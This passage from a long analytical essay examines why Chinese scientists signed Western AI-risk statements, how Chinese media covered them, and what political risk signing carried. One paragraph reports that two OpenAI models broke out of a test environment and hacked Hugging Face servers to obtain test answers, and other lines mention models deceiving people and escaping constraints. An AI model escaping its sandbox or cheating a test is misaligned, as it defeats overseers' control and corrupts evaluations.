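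Political caution holds up better as an explanation under this test. The organisers launched the call during a session of the United Nations General Assembly, and Chinese officials favour AI governance through the United Nations. The action plan from the Shanghai conference two months earlier had taken the same position, as Concordia AI reported. A cautious professor could sign the call and stay in line with Chinese foreign policy, which would be harder to do with a petition from a Californian nonprofit.

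Some details don't fit with extreme caution. The call lists "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers of AI, and its signatories include Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, whom the site describes as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and the organisation Taiwan AI Labs. The Chinese signatories may not have known who else would sign, but they could have checked later.

Zeng has gone further than his colleagues. In March 2026 he signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a declaration by former heads of state and invited experts. It criticizes AI for "enabling mass surveillance" and eroding civil liberties. Of the sixteen signatories, he was the only one from China. The declaration doesn't name any country, and Zeng is unusually well connected, so his signature is a poor guide to what less prominent Chinese researchers would dare to sign.

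Junior scientists are the better test of caution, and a few are on the IDAIS lists. He Tianxing, an assistant professor, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Yao is his dean at both Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, both researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, signed in Venice. Junior people may feel safe signing when a senior colleague or a major institution is involved, but it's equally possible that they get invited through senior colleagues. Caution and reach predict the same names, so we can't tell from the lists alone which explanation is right.

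Zeng's colleagues at the Institute of Automation didn't need a Western network to hear about the extinction statement, because one of its most prominent Chinese signatories worked there with them. None of them appears on the list of signatories from October 2024. They didn't sign the first four IDAIS joint statements either, on which Zeng is the only signatory who gives a post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His colleagues may have disagreed with him or thought it unwise to sign, or he may never have asked them.

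## How Chinese media reported the signatures

Scientists in China whom the organisers didn't know could still have read about the statements in the news. Whether signing seemed ordinary for a Chinese scientist depended partly on whether the article named anyone in China who had signed. Six mainland reports on the statements from 2023 to 2026 give a rough idea of how often this happened. Two named a Chinese signatory, and only the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao put one in a headline. But the party's newspapers did report the statements, and some of what they printed was more favourable to a slowdown than the public remarks of Chinese technology executives.

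### The pause letter

China Daily is the Communist Party's main English-language newspaper and is aimed mostly at foreign readers. On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became widely known, it endorsed the letter in a short unsigned opinion piece. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) describes a halt to giant AI systems as "the only way for humanity to prevent high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable". Zeng made much weaker claims for the pause when he defended it in May.

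The piece names only two signatories, Elon Musk and then Stuart Russell. The writer didn't ask whether Chinese laboratories should stop too. A remark about "potential risks to human survival" comes close to mentioning extinction, but it is about cutting-edge technology in general.

China appears only in the photo caption, which reports that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or slowdown. An editor probably took this from the paper's own news report from a few days earlier. Still, it is odd that a Chinese newspaper demanded a pause directly below a sentence about Chinese companies opposing one, without commenting on the disagreement. A foreign reader could easily have concluded that nobody in China had signed.

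One phrase in China Daily suggests that the writer worked from a Chinese translation of the letter. The letter calls for "shared safety protocols", which China Daily gave as "a security agreement", and the Chinese phrase *anquan xieyi* can mean either. The argument may therefore have first been made in Chinese rather than written for foreign readers, though a single phrase is weak evidence.

Another state newspaper, Global Times, which belongs to People's Daily, reported the physicist Jin Xianmin's objections to a pause under a headline stating that AI development "should not stop".

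Wenhui Bao, which the Shanghai party committee controls through a press group, has traditionally aimed at educated Chinese readers. On 12 May 2023 its science page carried two articles by 沈. The interview with Zeng was headlined, roughly, "Why he signed in support of pausing giant AI development". In the introduction, 沈 called him a Chinese scientist among more than a thousand signatories and gave his post at the Institute of Automation. None of the questions suggested that signing was improper. The first was why he thought a pause was necessary, and the last was what children should learn in the age of AI.

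The longer article beside it starts with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and its tone gradually becomes calmer. An early subheading describes humanity as caught once again in the "Collingridge dilemma", in which regulators can't foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and find it too late or too expensive to act once it does. The last two subheadings say that society has been fairly quick to put a bridle on AI, and that using technology to regulate technology is better than being anxious.

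Much of the reassurance came from Liang Zheng, of a Tsinghua institute for AI governance, and Zhang Weiqiang, of the AI security company RealAI. Liang told Shen that there was no need to worry too much, pointing out that cars had brakes before they went on sale to the masses and that manufacturers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. Zhang thought the technology wasn't so frightening as long as people could identify what AI had made, and his company had developed software to do this. Liang was not against limits. He praised China's draft rules on generative AI and signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025.

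Zeng also appears in the longer article, where 沈 quoted his view that large models only look intelligent but did not mention his signature. Shortly after the quote, 沈 reported that many technical experts did not think the situation was critical. Someone who read only that article would have taken Zeng for one of those experts.

沈 also gave a peculiar account of the letter. 沈 paraphrased its questions about whether to develop minds that might replace people and whether to risk losing control of civilisation, but then wrote that the signatories were not worried about AI soon surpassing human intelligence, and instead feared that it would dissolve the meaning of human existence and take apart social relationships. The claim that they were not worried is defensible if the emphasis is on "soon", since the letter gives no date. But 沈's account turns a warning partly about losing control into one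 about meaning and society. The article's clearest depiction of human extinction comes from a science-fiction story by Liu Cixin, in which people die out because they never make mistakes.

Wenhui Bao presented the views of a supporter of the pause fairly and printed reasons not to panic alongside the interview. Even Hinton, the most alarmed person on the page, calls the idea of stopping AI development naive.

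### The extinction statement

Fortune's Chinese edition published a translated report by Bove (2023) on 3 June 2023, four days after the extinction statement came out. The report emphasised the risk of extinction, starting with the caption under a photograph of Sam Altman. Bove listed Altman first among the signatories, followed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and listed nobody from China. The report named Musk as the leading signatory of the earlier pause letter.

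Bove didn't take a side. The report included experts who thought talk of extinction was counterproductive when AI was already spreading misinformation and bias, and others who suspected chief executives of using such talk to distract people from those problems.

The missing Chinese names have little significance. The Center for AI Safety's own press release opened with Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The American magazine followed the organisers in leading with some of the same men, and its Chinese edition translated the article. The list itself had Chinese names near the top, but the Chinese edition didn't need to check the list to translate the article.

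This one article can't represent mainland coverage of the extinction statement. News organisations worldwide, surely including Chinese ones, covered the launch, and some may well have named Zeng.

### The superintelligence statement

Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster in which Chinese state companies hold large stakes, has a news site for mainland readers. Its 2025 report on the superintelligence statement drew on the Financial Times and named Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, but not Zeng. The Financial Times may have chosen the names. The omission is consistent with Zeng not having signed, but a reporter with room for two Chinese scientists might also have chosen Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, over him even if he had signed.

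Mainland readers could learn from Phoenix that two of China's most eminent computer scientists wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but People's Daily's best-known article on the subject did not report this.

### One interview, two versions

People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, published its interview with Zeng on page 7 on 9 January 2026. It appeared in a column where one of the paper's commentators talks to a guest, who needn't be a scientist. The conversation with Zeng opened with a petition from an American nonprofit. When the column returned to AI in September 2026, the guest was a commentator from another newspaper, and the conversation opened with the opportunities of AI and a quotation from Xi Jinping.

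The commentator Peng Fei wrote in People's Daily that a large number of scientists and well-known political and business figures around the world had signed a statement on superintelligence, and he asked Zeng why. He said the statement called for the development of superintelligence to be put off for now (*zanhuan*, 暂缓). When China Daily ran its English excerpts on 12 February, an editor's note described an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition", with support from "some scientists", including AI pioneers. The Chinese wording makes the request sound milder and its support stronger than the English wording does.

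Both descriptions are slightly inaccurate. The statement uses the word "prohibition" but doesn't describe the prohibition as temporary, and both descriptions leave out the conditions for lifting it. Peng's milder verb may not be an attempt to tone the statement down, since Russell, who signed it, also denied that it was a ban in the usual sense.

Neither version mentions the Future of Life Institute or names any signatory. Neither calls Zeng a signatory of this statement or mentions that he had signed the two earlier ones. He may not have signed in 2025, which would explain the first omission. But his earlier signatures were public knowledge and would have been a natural way to introduce him in an article about why scientists sign such statements. Peng may have preferred to present him as a neutral expert, or may have wanted to avoid linking a party newspaper's guest to a foreign campaign.

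China Daily added that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily", while People's Daily printed no disclaimer. The disclaimer is evidently China Daily's standard wording for excerpts from other outlets, rather than a sign of unease. China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), an interview with a former vice-minister of science and technology about the smart economy, has the same sentence in the same place. The Macau Post Daily kept the disclaimer when it reprinted China Daily's excerpts on 24 February.

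China Daily's cuts matter more than the disclaimer, because they removed all of Peng's questions, which are the best evidence of how the party's newspaper approached the subject. Peng was sceptical at first. He said that people had always ended up with the benefits of a new technology while avoiding the harms, and asked why superintelligence should be different. After Zeng's answer he called the problem urgent. Later he complained that some developed countries were racing towards superintelligence with "the accelerator pressed to the floor", and asked how to keep blind competition from ending in loss of control. English readers therefore did not see that a commentator for the country's most authoritative newspaper had accepted that the danger was real and put much of the blame on other countries.

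A smaller cut in the English version changed which countries Zeng was asking to act. In the Chinese text, the duty to prevent reckless development falls especially on "developed countries" with advanced technology, while in the English it falls on "those countries with advanced AI technologies". China describes itself as a developing country, so the Chinese wording refers mainly to the United States and its allies, but the English wording clearly includes China. An editor may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but the cut made Zeng seem more even-handed to foreign readers than to Chinese readers.

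The word "extinction" appears in neither version, although the statement's preamble includes it. The Chinese version comes closer, because Zeng's last sentence warns of a situation that is *wan jie bu fu* (万劫不复), an old idiom for ruin without hope of recovery. China Daily translated this as "irreversible and perilous". Its editors also cut his remarks about models that deceive people and his statement that the core risk is loss of control.

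The English headline is nevertheless bolder than the Chinese one. People's Daily asked why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, without taking a position, while China Daily chose "Better slow than sorry". Foreign readers therefore got a clearer call to slow down, with fewer of the reasons for it. The Chinese text was easy to find because Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, reposted it in full the day it came out.

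### Extinction in the headlines

Editors elsewhere in China were willing to print the word "extinction". Guancha (观察者网), a privately funded nationalist news site in Shanghai, covered Zeng's speech at the World Peace Forum in July 2026 as an exclusive. The headline quotes him on AI replacing people and on the risk of human extinction "always" being present. Zeng's first quotation in the story is about the duty to control AI, so an editor passed over it for the more frightening line. The story is only a few paragraphs long and quotes no second expert to reassure the reader. It doesn't mention Zeng's signatures, but few reporters covering a speech would bring up three-year-old petitions.

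The story on Sina, a large commercial portal, also carries a disclaimer, in a block of text about copyright complaints. Neither this disclaimer nor China Daily's suggests disapproval of Zeng.

Two months later, warnings from American AI companies produced similar headlines. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening of a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers. Guangming Online, the site of another party newspaper, reposted the report on 10 September. The headline announced a "doomsday warning" that AI could destroy humanity "in the future" if it got out of control. The first sentence was more alarming, reporting the researchers' warning that this could happen within the decade. Global Times took the story from the American outlet Axios and kept its caveat that the researchers did not see a high threat as imminent. That same month, Global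 Times also carried the views of analysts who dismissed an American slowdown proposal as self-serving.

That afternoon Guancha published a longer and more dramatic article on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The headline of 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) refers to "alien minds" that may escape control, and the subheading describes digital life growing inside giant computers. The writer called it frightening that, as Pachocki admitted, no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems, and added, without attributing the claim to anyone, that humanity may well be losing its understanding and control of AI. Guancha, a nationalist site, took Pachocki's essay at face value, though it could easily have treated it as an advertisement for OpenAI.

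The frightened experts in both September stories worked for American companies. A reader who saw only these stories would learn that people at Anthropic and OpenAI worried that AI might destroy humanity, but might not learn that scientists in Beijing had signed similar warnings.

### Hong Kong, Macau and the trade press

Outlets that explain China to outsiders were much quicker to point out the Chinese names. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, interviewed five signatories of the pause letter and mentioned both Chinese support and Musk in its headline. TechNode began its short item on the extinction statement with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then named all three Chinese experts it had counted. It also mentioned an article Zeng had co-written in 2020 on cooperation between cultures in AI ethics.

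A global petition becomes newsworthy for an English-language site about Chinese technology when someone Chinese signs it, so the coverage doesn't show that these editors were braver than those on the mainland.

Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, had no such reason to look for Chinese names. *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) opens with Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, beside a photograph of Bengio. Its headline is much weaker than its first sentence, in which the signatories call for an end to developing this kind of AI. Nobody would suspect a political motive for RTHK's use of "caution", which is a reason to be careful about inferring one from People's Daily's use of *zanhuan*.

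### How much so few reports can show

The table compares mainland reports from 2023 and 2026 on the same points. The last three are about warnings in general, not about any of the three statements.

| Report | Owner | Chinese signatories named | First person named | Extinction | Side taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily, April 2023 | Communist Party | None | Elon Musk | "Risks to human survival" | For a pause |
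| 沈 in Wenhui Bao, May 2023 | Shanghai party committee | Zeng, in a headline | Zeng in the interview, Hinton in the longer article | Through a science-fiction story | Sympathetic interview, reassuring article |
| Bove in Fortune's Chinese edition, June 2023 | Edition of an American magazine | None | Sam Altman | Prominent | None |
| People's Daily, January 2026 | Party's Central Committee | None | Peng Fei, then Zeng, as speakers | Not mentioned | Sympathetic to slowing down |
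| China Daily, February 2026 | Communist Party | None | Zeng, as guest | Not mentioned | Headline for slowing down |
| 观察者网, July 2026 | Private | Not about a statement | Zeng, as speaker | In the headline | None |
| Cowhig's translation of Global Times, September 2026 | People's Daily | Not about a statement | Three Anthropic researchers, unnamed | In the headline | None in the opening |
| 观察者网, September 2026 | Private | Not about a statement | Jakub Pachocki | Loss of control in the headline | Alarmed |

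Wenhui Bao put Zeng's signature in a headline, so Chinese editors were not under orders never to name people who signed Western statements. Extinction by AI was not a forbidden subject either, since Global Times and Guancha led with it. There was no single official line on the pause letter in 2023, because state newspapers published strong arguments both for and against it.

Two of six Chinese media reports on the statements named Chinese signatories, counting Phoenix. Even if those six had been drawn at random from everything published in China, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4 and 78 per cent. They were not drawn at random, and they leave out television and WeChat, where many Chinese people get their news, as well as anything that censors deleted.

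Ownership doesn't consistently predict which reports named Chinese signatories either. The party-owned Wenhui Bao named one, while the Chinese edition of an American magazine did not. The source of the material seems to have mattered more. 沈 interviewed a signatory, whereas the reports in Fortune's Chinese edition and on Phoenix's site used names that foreign journalists may have chosen. Self-interest also encourages outlets to name signatories. Tsinghua AIR put Yao and its founding dean, Ya-Qin Zhang, in the headline of its article on the London dialogue's joint statement.

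In 2023 a party newspaper openly asked Zeng why he had signed, and in 2026 a more senior one asked him why other people had. Signing may have become more sensitive in between, or the questions may have differed because the newspapers have different ranks and readerships and were asking about different statements. If Zeng never signed the second statement, Peng could only have asked about other people's reasons.

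## What political exposure signing carried

Reporters and analysts who have written about the Chinese signatories don't describe any penalty for signing, and no well-known Chinese rule mentions foreign open letters. But officials could apply several broad rules to a signature, and they enforce such rules selectively. The risk therefore depended mainly on how closely a statement matched government policy at the time. By that measure, the extinction statement was the safest of the three to sign. Party publications have since moved closer to its position, while calls for a slowdown have become harder to distinguish from American efforts to hold China back.

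### Rules that could cover a signature

The strictest limits on speech apply to members of the Communist Party. Since 2015 the party's disciplinary regulations have made it an offence to "improperly discuss" (*wangyi*, 妄议) the central leadership's major policies in public, including online. The 2018 and 2023 revisions kept this offence, so it was in force when each of the three statements came out.

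An online signature is public, and the party's ban on improper discussion of major policies is worded vaguely enough to cover one. AI development is a major national policy, so a hostile official could argue that a party member who asked for a pause had broken the ban. The argument would be much weaker against someone who signed only the extinction statement, which doesn't mention any policy. The party has mostly used the charge against officials, often alongside corruption charges. Responsible AI UK's profile of Zeng doesn't mention whether he is a party member, but English-language profiles of scientists rarely would.

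Ministry of Education rules from 2018 prohibit university teachers from saying or doing anything, in class or elsewhere, that goes against the party's line and policies. The signatories who taught at Tsinghua and Wuhan University had to follow these rules whether or not they were party members.

State researchers have got into serious trouble for remarks much less public than an open letter. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which is separate from Zeng's academy. He had reportedly criticised Xi Jinping and the handling of the economy in a private chat group. Such criticism is much more politically sensitive than a warning about AI labs.

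The best-known Chinese case involving signatures is Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy from December 2008. Police detained Liu Xiaobo, who helped write it, shortly before it came out, and a court later sentenced him to eleven years in prison. Police also questioned many of the other signatories, whom the document identified by name. Charter 08 asked for an end to one-party rule, whereas the AI statements don't mention China's political system. So although the case shows that signing a document can be dangerous in China, it doesn't show that signing the AI statements was.

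Rules on foreign contacts restrict scientists' travel more than their work at a desk. Staff at state universities and institutes need approval for official trips abroad, and the state secrets law requires anyone with access to classified work to get permission before leaving the country. No well-known rule requires similar approval to sign a statement online. An institute could still have an internal rule requiring staff to report their dealings with foreign organisations, which outsiders would probably never see.

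Flying to Oxford or Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety involved more paperwork than signing the pause letter. But the paperwork also gave some protection, because somebody in authority had approved the trip. A scientist who signed an American petition at home may not have needed permission, and so would have had no approval to point to afterwards.

A separate law, in force since 2017, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or file notice of a temporary activity before they work in mainland China. People there may not take money from an unregistered group or carry out activities on its behalf. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety is known to have registered. Signing a text on an American website could hardly be described as carrying out an activity for the site's owner, and no well-known case involves someone who only signed such a text.

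A scientist who collected colleagues' signatures in Beijing at the institute's request would be in a weaker position than one who only signed. That risk may have mattered more than the risk of signing, since petitions tend to spread through people who recruit their friends.

### How each statement compared with policy

| Statement | Chinese policy at the time | Likely friction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | Some in principle, little in practice |
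| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Develop AI and pay more attention to its risks | Little |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Spread AI through the whole economy, under human control | The most, though less than the word "prohibition" suggests |

The pause letter conflicted with the spirit of Chinese policy more than with its substance. The 2017 national AI plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030 and did not provide for stopping. But Chinese companies' models lagged behind GPT-4, and a pause would have given them time to catch up, so officials in Beijing had little reason to be angry with a professor who asked for one. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading committee, called for attention to both developing artificial general intelligence and preventing its risks. Zeng defended his signature in Wenhui Bao two weeks later.

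The timing of the extinction statement was lucky for its Chinese signatories. The day it came out, 30 May 2023, Xi chaired a meeting of the party's National Security Commission, which called for better governance of AI security. The commission was probably thinking more of data and political stability than of human extinction, but a professor who had signed could truthfully say that the leadership was worried about AI too. When Zeng spoke about extinction at the United Nations Security Council that July, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned the same meeting against letting AI become a runaway horse.

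Both 2023 statements came out before China had set out a detailed position on AI that they could support or contradict. Xi announced one, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, the day the first of the international dialogues opened in Oxford. The initiative calls on countries to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to their risk. It also states that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

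Chinese scientists could cite the initiative from then on, and Zeng did. In the January interview with People's Daily (2026), he said that it deserved to be promoted worldwide and, in the next sentence, that it was better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into ruin.

The part about an equal right to develop AI is less helpful to anyone who wants a prohibition. By October 2025 the government was also pushing AI much harder at home. Two months before the superintelligence statement, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which Cowhig describes as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The statement came out on 22 October, while the party's Central Committee was meeting in Beijing to discuss the next five-year plan.

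A prohibition on superintelligence would leave nearly all of AI Plus alone, which is mostly about putting AI to use in factories, clinics and government offices. Officials had also already acknowledged the danger in a national AI safety framework published in September 2024, which listed the possibility that AI would one day try to seize control from humans. The text that Andrew Yao and Peng Zhang signed partly matched the official view of the risks, but the prohibition it called for was not official policy.

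### The slowdown calls of 2026

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi compared AI to the legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said he wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Two days later, an unnamed commentator explained the comparison on the website of Qiushi, the journal of the party's Central Committee. The commentator wrote in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) that "steadiness without speed is stagnation" and that speed without steadiness is reckless. The government's position leaves some room to argue for more caution, but very little for a halt.

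Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find the answers to the test. On 24 July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on Qiushi's website, that what people had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, and reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also gave a few lines to Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated, but concluded that more and more people consider the risk real.

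Up to this point the article could have come from a Western AI safety group. But Zhong argued that people must "by no means" refuse to develop or use AI, and should speed up its governance instead. Zhong also said leading companies should proceed prudently and add guardrails to their models. Zhong blamed the accident partly on the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

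Four days later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏*, names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, particularly once AI systems design their own successors. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

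In substance, this was a smaller request than the pause letter, and the Chinese government could have found much of it acceptable because it called for international coordination. But signing would have been awkward in a different way for a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, because the text was a request from lab employees to the United States government, which a Chinese state employee should not be lobbying.

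At about the same time, People's Daily published an interview with Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated into English. Xue distinguished three types of AI risk: misuse, disruption to society and loss of control. He called loss of control the most worrying. He mentioned that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause. The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asked whether a pause could work.

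Xue didn't answer directly. He described a cycle in which AI improves itself without engineers, so that nobody knows how capable it might become, and said that this stage "must be avoided". He was demanding that development stop somewhere, though he avoided calling it a pause. A party newspaper was willing to discuss a pause as a serious question in an interview that also included warm praise for Xi's foresight and the party's ability to learn.

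The mood changed in September. On the 12th, Amodei published his essay calling for a worldwide slowdown. He wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but also that Americans and everyone else would be in grave danger if China took the lead in AI. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he wanted democracies to have the largest possible lead over autocracies. A Chinese scientist could hardly have endorsed the essay without endorsing a permanent disadvantage for China.

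Asked about the essay two days later, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) presents this mainly as a reply to the CEO's call for limits on China. Guo didn't specify whether he meant fear of AI or fear of China, but fear of China fits better with "confrontation" and "vicious competition" and with what Chinese publications have printed since.

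That same week China published the third edition of its AI safety framework. It covers autonomous agents, the hacking abilities of advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. The News International quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The two agree about much of the danger but not about who should slow down or who should decide.

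### What the security minister was afraid of

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI the day after Amodei's. His ministry handles counter-espionage, so his opinion matters more than most to scientists with foreign contacts. The essay appeared in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site summarising a Bloomberg report.

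Chen's greatest worry was that "hostile forces" would use AI to wage war on public opinion, using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and deepen social divisions. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) also reports his warning of danger to the country's political, institutional and ideological security. He added that AI would make it easier for foreign intelligence services to collect secrets. These reports don't mention human extinction.

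Chen did not want AI development to slow. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between major powers, and treats innovation as the driving force and security as a minimum requirement. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) emphasises his call to swiftly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control risks.

None of these accounts mentions signing an AI safety petition as a danger. But a petition from abroad is an attempt to influence opinion, on a subject that the minister considers a contest between states. His ministry also warned Chinese experts about traps that foreigners set for them overseas, in a 2024 notice that Cowhig translated. A cautious researcher could reasonably decide not to answer such emails, though a famous professor with friends in government could just as reasonably ignore the warning and would probably be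 safe.

### A threat to human survival, in the party's journal

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), which is closer to the extinction statement than anything else that has appeared in a leading party publication. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even pose a major safety risk "threatening human survival". The article gives no affiliation for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name.

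This is one sentence in a long article, and it follows mentions of deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that shorten the time for military decisions. Much of the rest is about how unequally AI is distributed between rich and poor countries. Qing proposes red lines, better tools for detecting risk, and cooperation through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Qing wants countries to start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, and thinks industry should keep reasonable room to experiment, but does not propose a slowdown.

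Qiushi's editors wouldn't have printed the sentence if the subject were forbidden, but one author's sentence doesn't oblige anyone to agree, and it hasn't become standard wording. Two weeks later, People's Daily published Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), which argued for "safe and controllable" AI. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, listed invented answers, misuse of data, deepfakes and loss of control as risks. He wanted close monitoring and human backup for high-risk systems, and lighter rules for the rest. He quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control but didn't mention human survival.

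The Qiushi sentence also came nearly three and a half years too late to reassure anyone deciding whether to sign the extinction statement in May 2023. It does suggest that the Chinese signatories' support for the statement would be difficult to use against them now. On this one question, they were closer to the party's journal than the American signatories were to President Trump, who called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in September 2026, according to The News International.

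### Why a warning is safer than a request

A warning that AI might kill everyone doesn't require the Chinese government to do anything it objects to. The warning can even be useful to the government, because it supports stronger regulation, which the party says it is good at. Zhong used the Hugging Face break-in to argue that the American approach had let AI get out of control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers in Beijing as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. An official with that view can take an extinction warning as a reason to govern AI better.

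Unlike a prediction about the future of humanity, a request to slow down requires someone to give up time, money or an advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian, in remarks that The News International repeats, that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't put it at risk after years of closing the gap with American models. A scientist who asks for a slowdown publicly disagrees with that priority, which is closer to the party's offence of improper discussion than any such prediction is.

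The effect of a slowdown also depends on how far Chinese companies trail American ones. A pause at GPT-4 would mostly have stopped Americans. Chinese companies have since become far more capable, and a halt would now stop them too, so signing the same letter, which carried little political risk in 2023, could be more provocative today.

A serious objection to this distinction is that Zeng did ask for a slightly slower pace in People's Daily, and nothing suggests that the newspaper disapproved. Xue came close to doing the same. But both men spoke in their own words to a party newspaper and praised Chinese policy in the same conversation, and Zeng put the greatest responsibility on developed countries. A signatory can't do any of this, because the text is already written. Who publishes the request, and who is asked to slow down, may matter as much as the request itself.

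Warning of extinction also carried risk. In 2023 no major Chinese policy document had used such language, and a state employee who introduced it at the UN Security Council could have embarrassed the government. Zeng avoided one obvious source of embarrassment by speaking about AI in general rather than about Chinese companies or regulators.

### What happened to the signatories

Zeng's later career is the easiest to follow of any signatory's. He joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. By April 2025 he was running his Beijing safety institute and a Beijing key laboratory, and by July 2026 he held his chair at Renmin University.

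The secretary-general awarded the seat on the advisory body, so it wasn't a reward from Beijing. But the body worked for almost a year, and a Chinese state employee would have found it hard to take part against his employer's wishes. The laboratory is better evidence of official acceptance, because the city's science authorities award the title "Beijing key laboratory".

Responsible AI UK also lists him on two national committees, one on AI governance and one on AI ethics, and as co-chair of an AI committee at the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the government. The profile is undated but mentions the safety institute, so it was probably written well after the 2023 signatures. If it was up to date, he had kept his place as a government adviser.

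His move to Renmin can be dated only approximately. People's Daily still placed him at the Institute of Automation in an interview on 9 January 2026. China Daily did the same in February, but may have copied the post from that interview. The July report by 观察者网 doesn't say when he took up the chair and doesn't mention the Academy.

He therefore probably moved in the first half of 2026, though he could have accepted the chair earlier and held both posts. He may still have a position at the Academy, since news stories rarely list every job a professor has. Neither the timing nor the new post shows why he moved, which was three years after he signed the earlier statements.

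Ya-Qin Zhang also remained in good standing at Tsinghua. In May 2026 Tsinghua AIR described him as a chair professor and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for people who aren't Chinese citizens. His case is therefore a poor guide to the risks for an ordinary Chinese professor. He and Yao both attended the London dialogue in April, six months after they reportedly signed the superintelligence statement, so signing evidently hadn't stopped either of them from travelling.

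The obvious risk for Peng Zhang was commercial. His company, Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, less than three months after the superintelligence statement. Chinese companies must file with the country's securities regulator before listing there. That would have been a convenient time to make trouble for him, but as far as outsiders can tell, nobody did.

Less is known about the others. Xianyuan Zhan and Brian Tse signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, which people are unlikely to do if their first signature got them into serious trouble. No similar evidence is on record for Hengjin Cai, Hongwei Qin or the start-up founders who signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety still listed five of the mainland signatories in January 2026, and a signatory under pressure could presumably have asked it to remove their name.

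All this is weak evidence that signing was safe. Nobody appears to have asked the signatories, their employers or colleagues who declined to sign. The penalties a university would most likely use are also the hardest to see from outside, such as a talk with the party secretary, a refused trip or a grant that goes to someone else. A professor penalized this way would have good reason not to tell a journalist.

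Only about fifteen people on the mainland are known by name to have signed. If each had run a one-in-ten risk of punishment, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that all of them escaped it. Those at the top of the lists, at least, were also unusually well protected, since many were eminent and had official contacts. A junior researcher at the Institute of Automation couldn't learn much about the risk from what happened to Zeng, and any who decided not to sign have left no record of why.

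## What the signatures show about China's position

Western writers who want to know whether Beijing would accept limits on AI have treated the Chinese signatures as a clue. They reason that the party watches its scientists closely, so a professor at a state academy who signs a call for a pause presumably knows that the state doesn't mind, and that a state that doesn't mind might one day agree to limits. This inference holds only if officials knew about the signature and their silence reflects what they think about limits.

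### What MIRI infers

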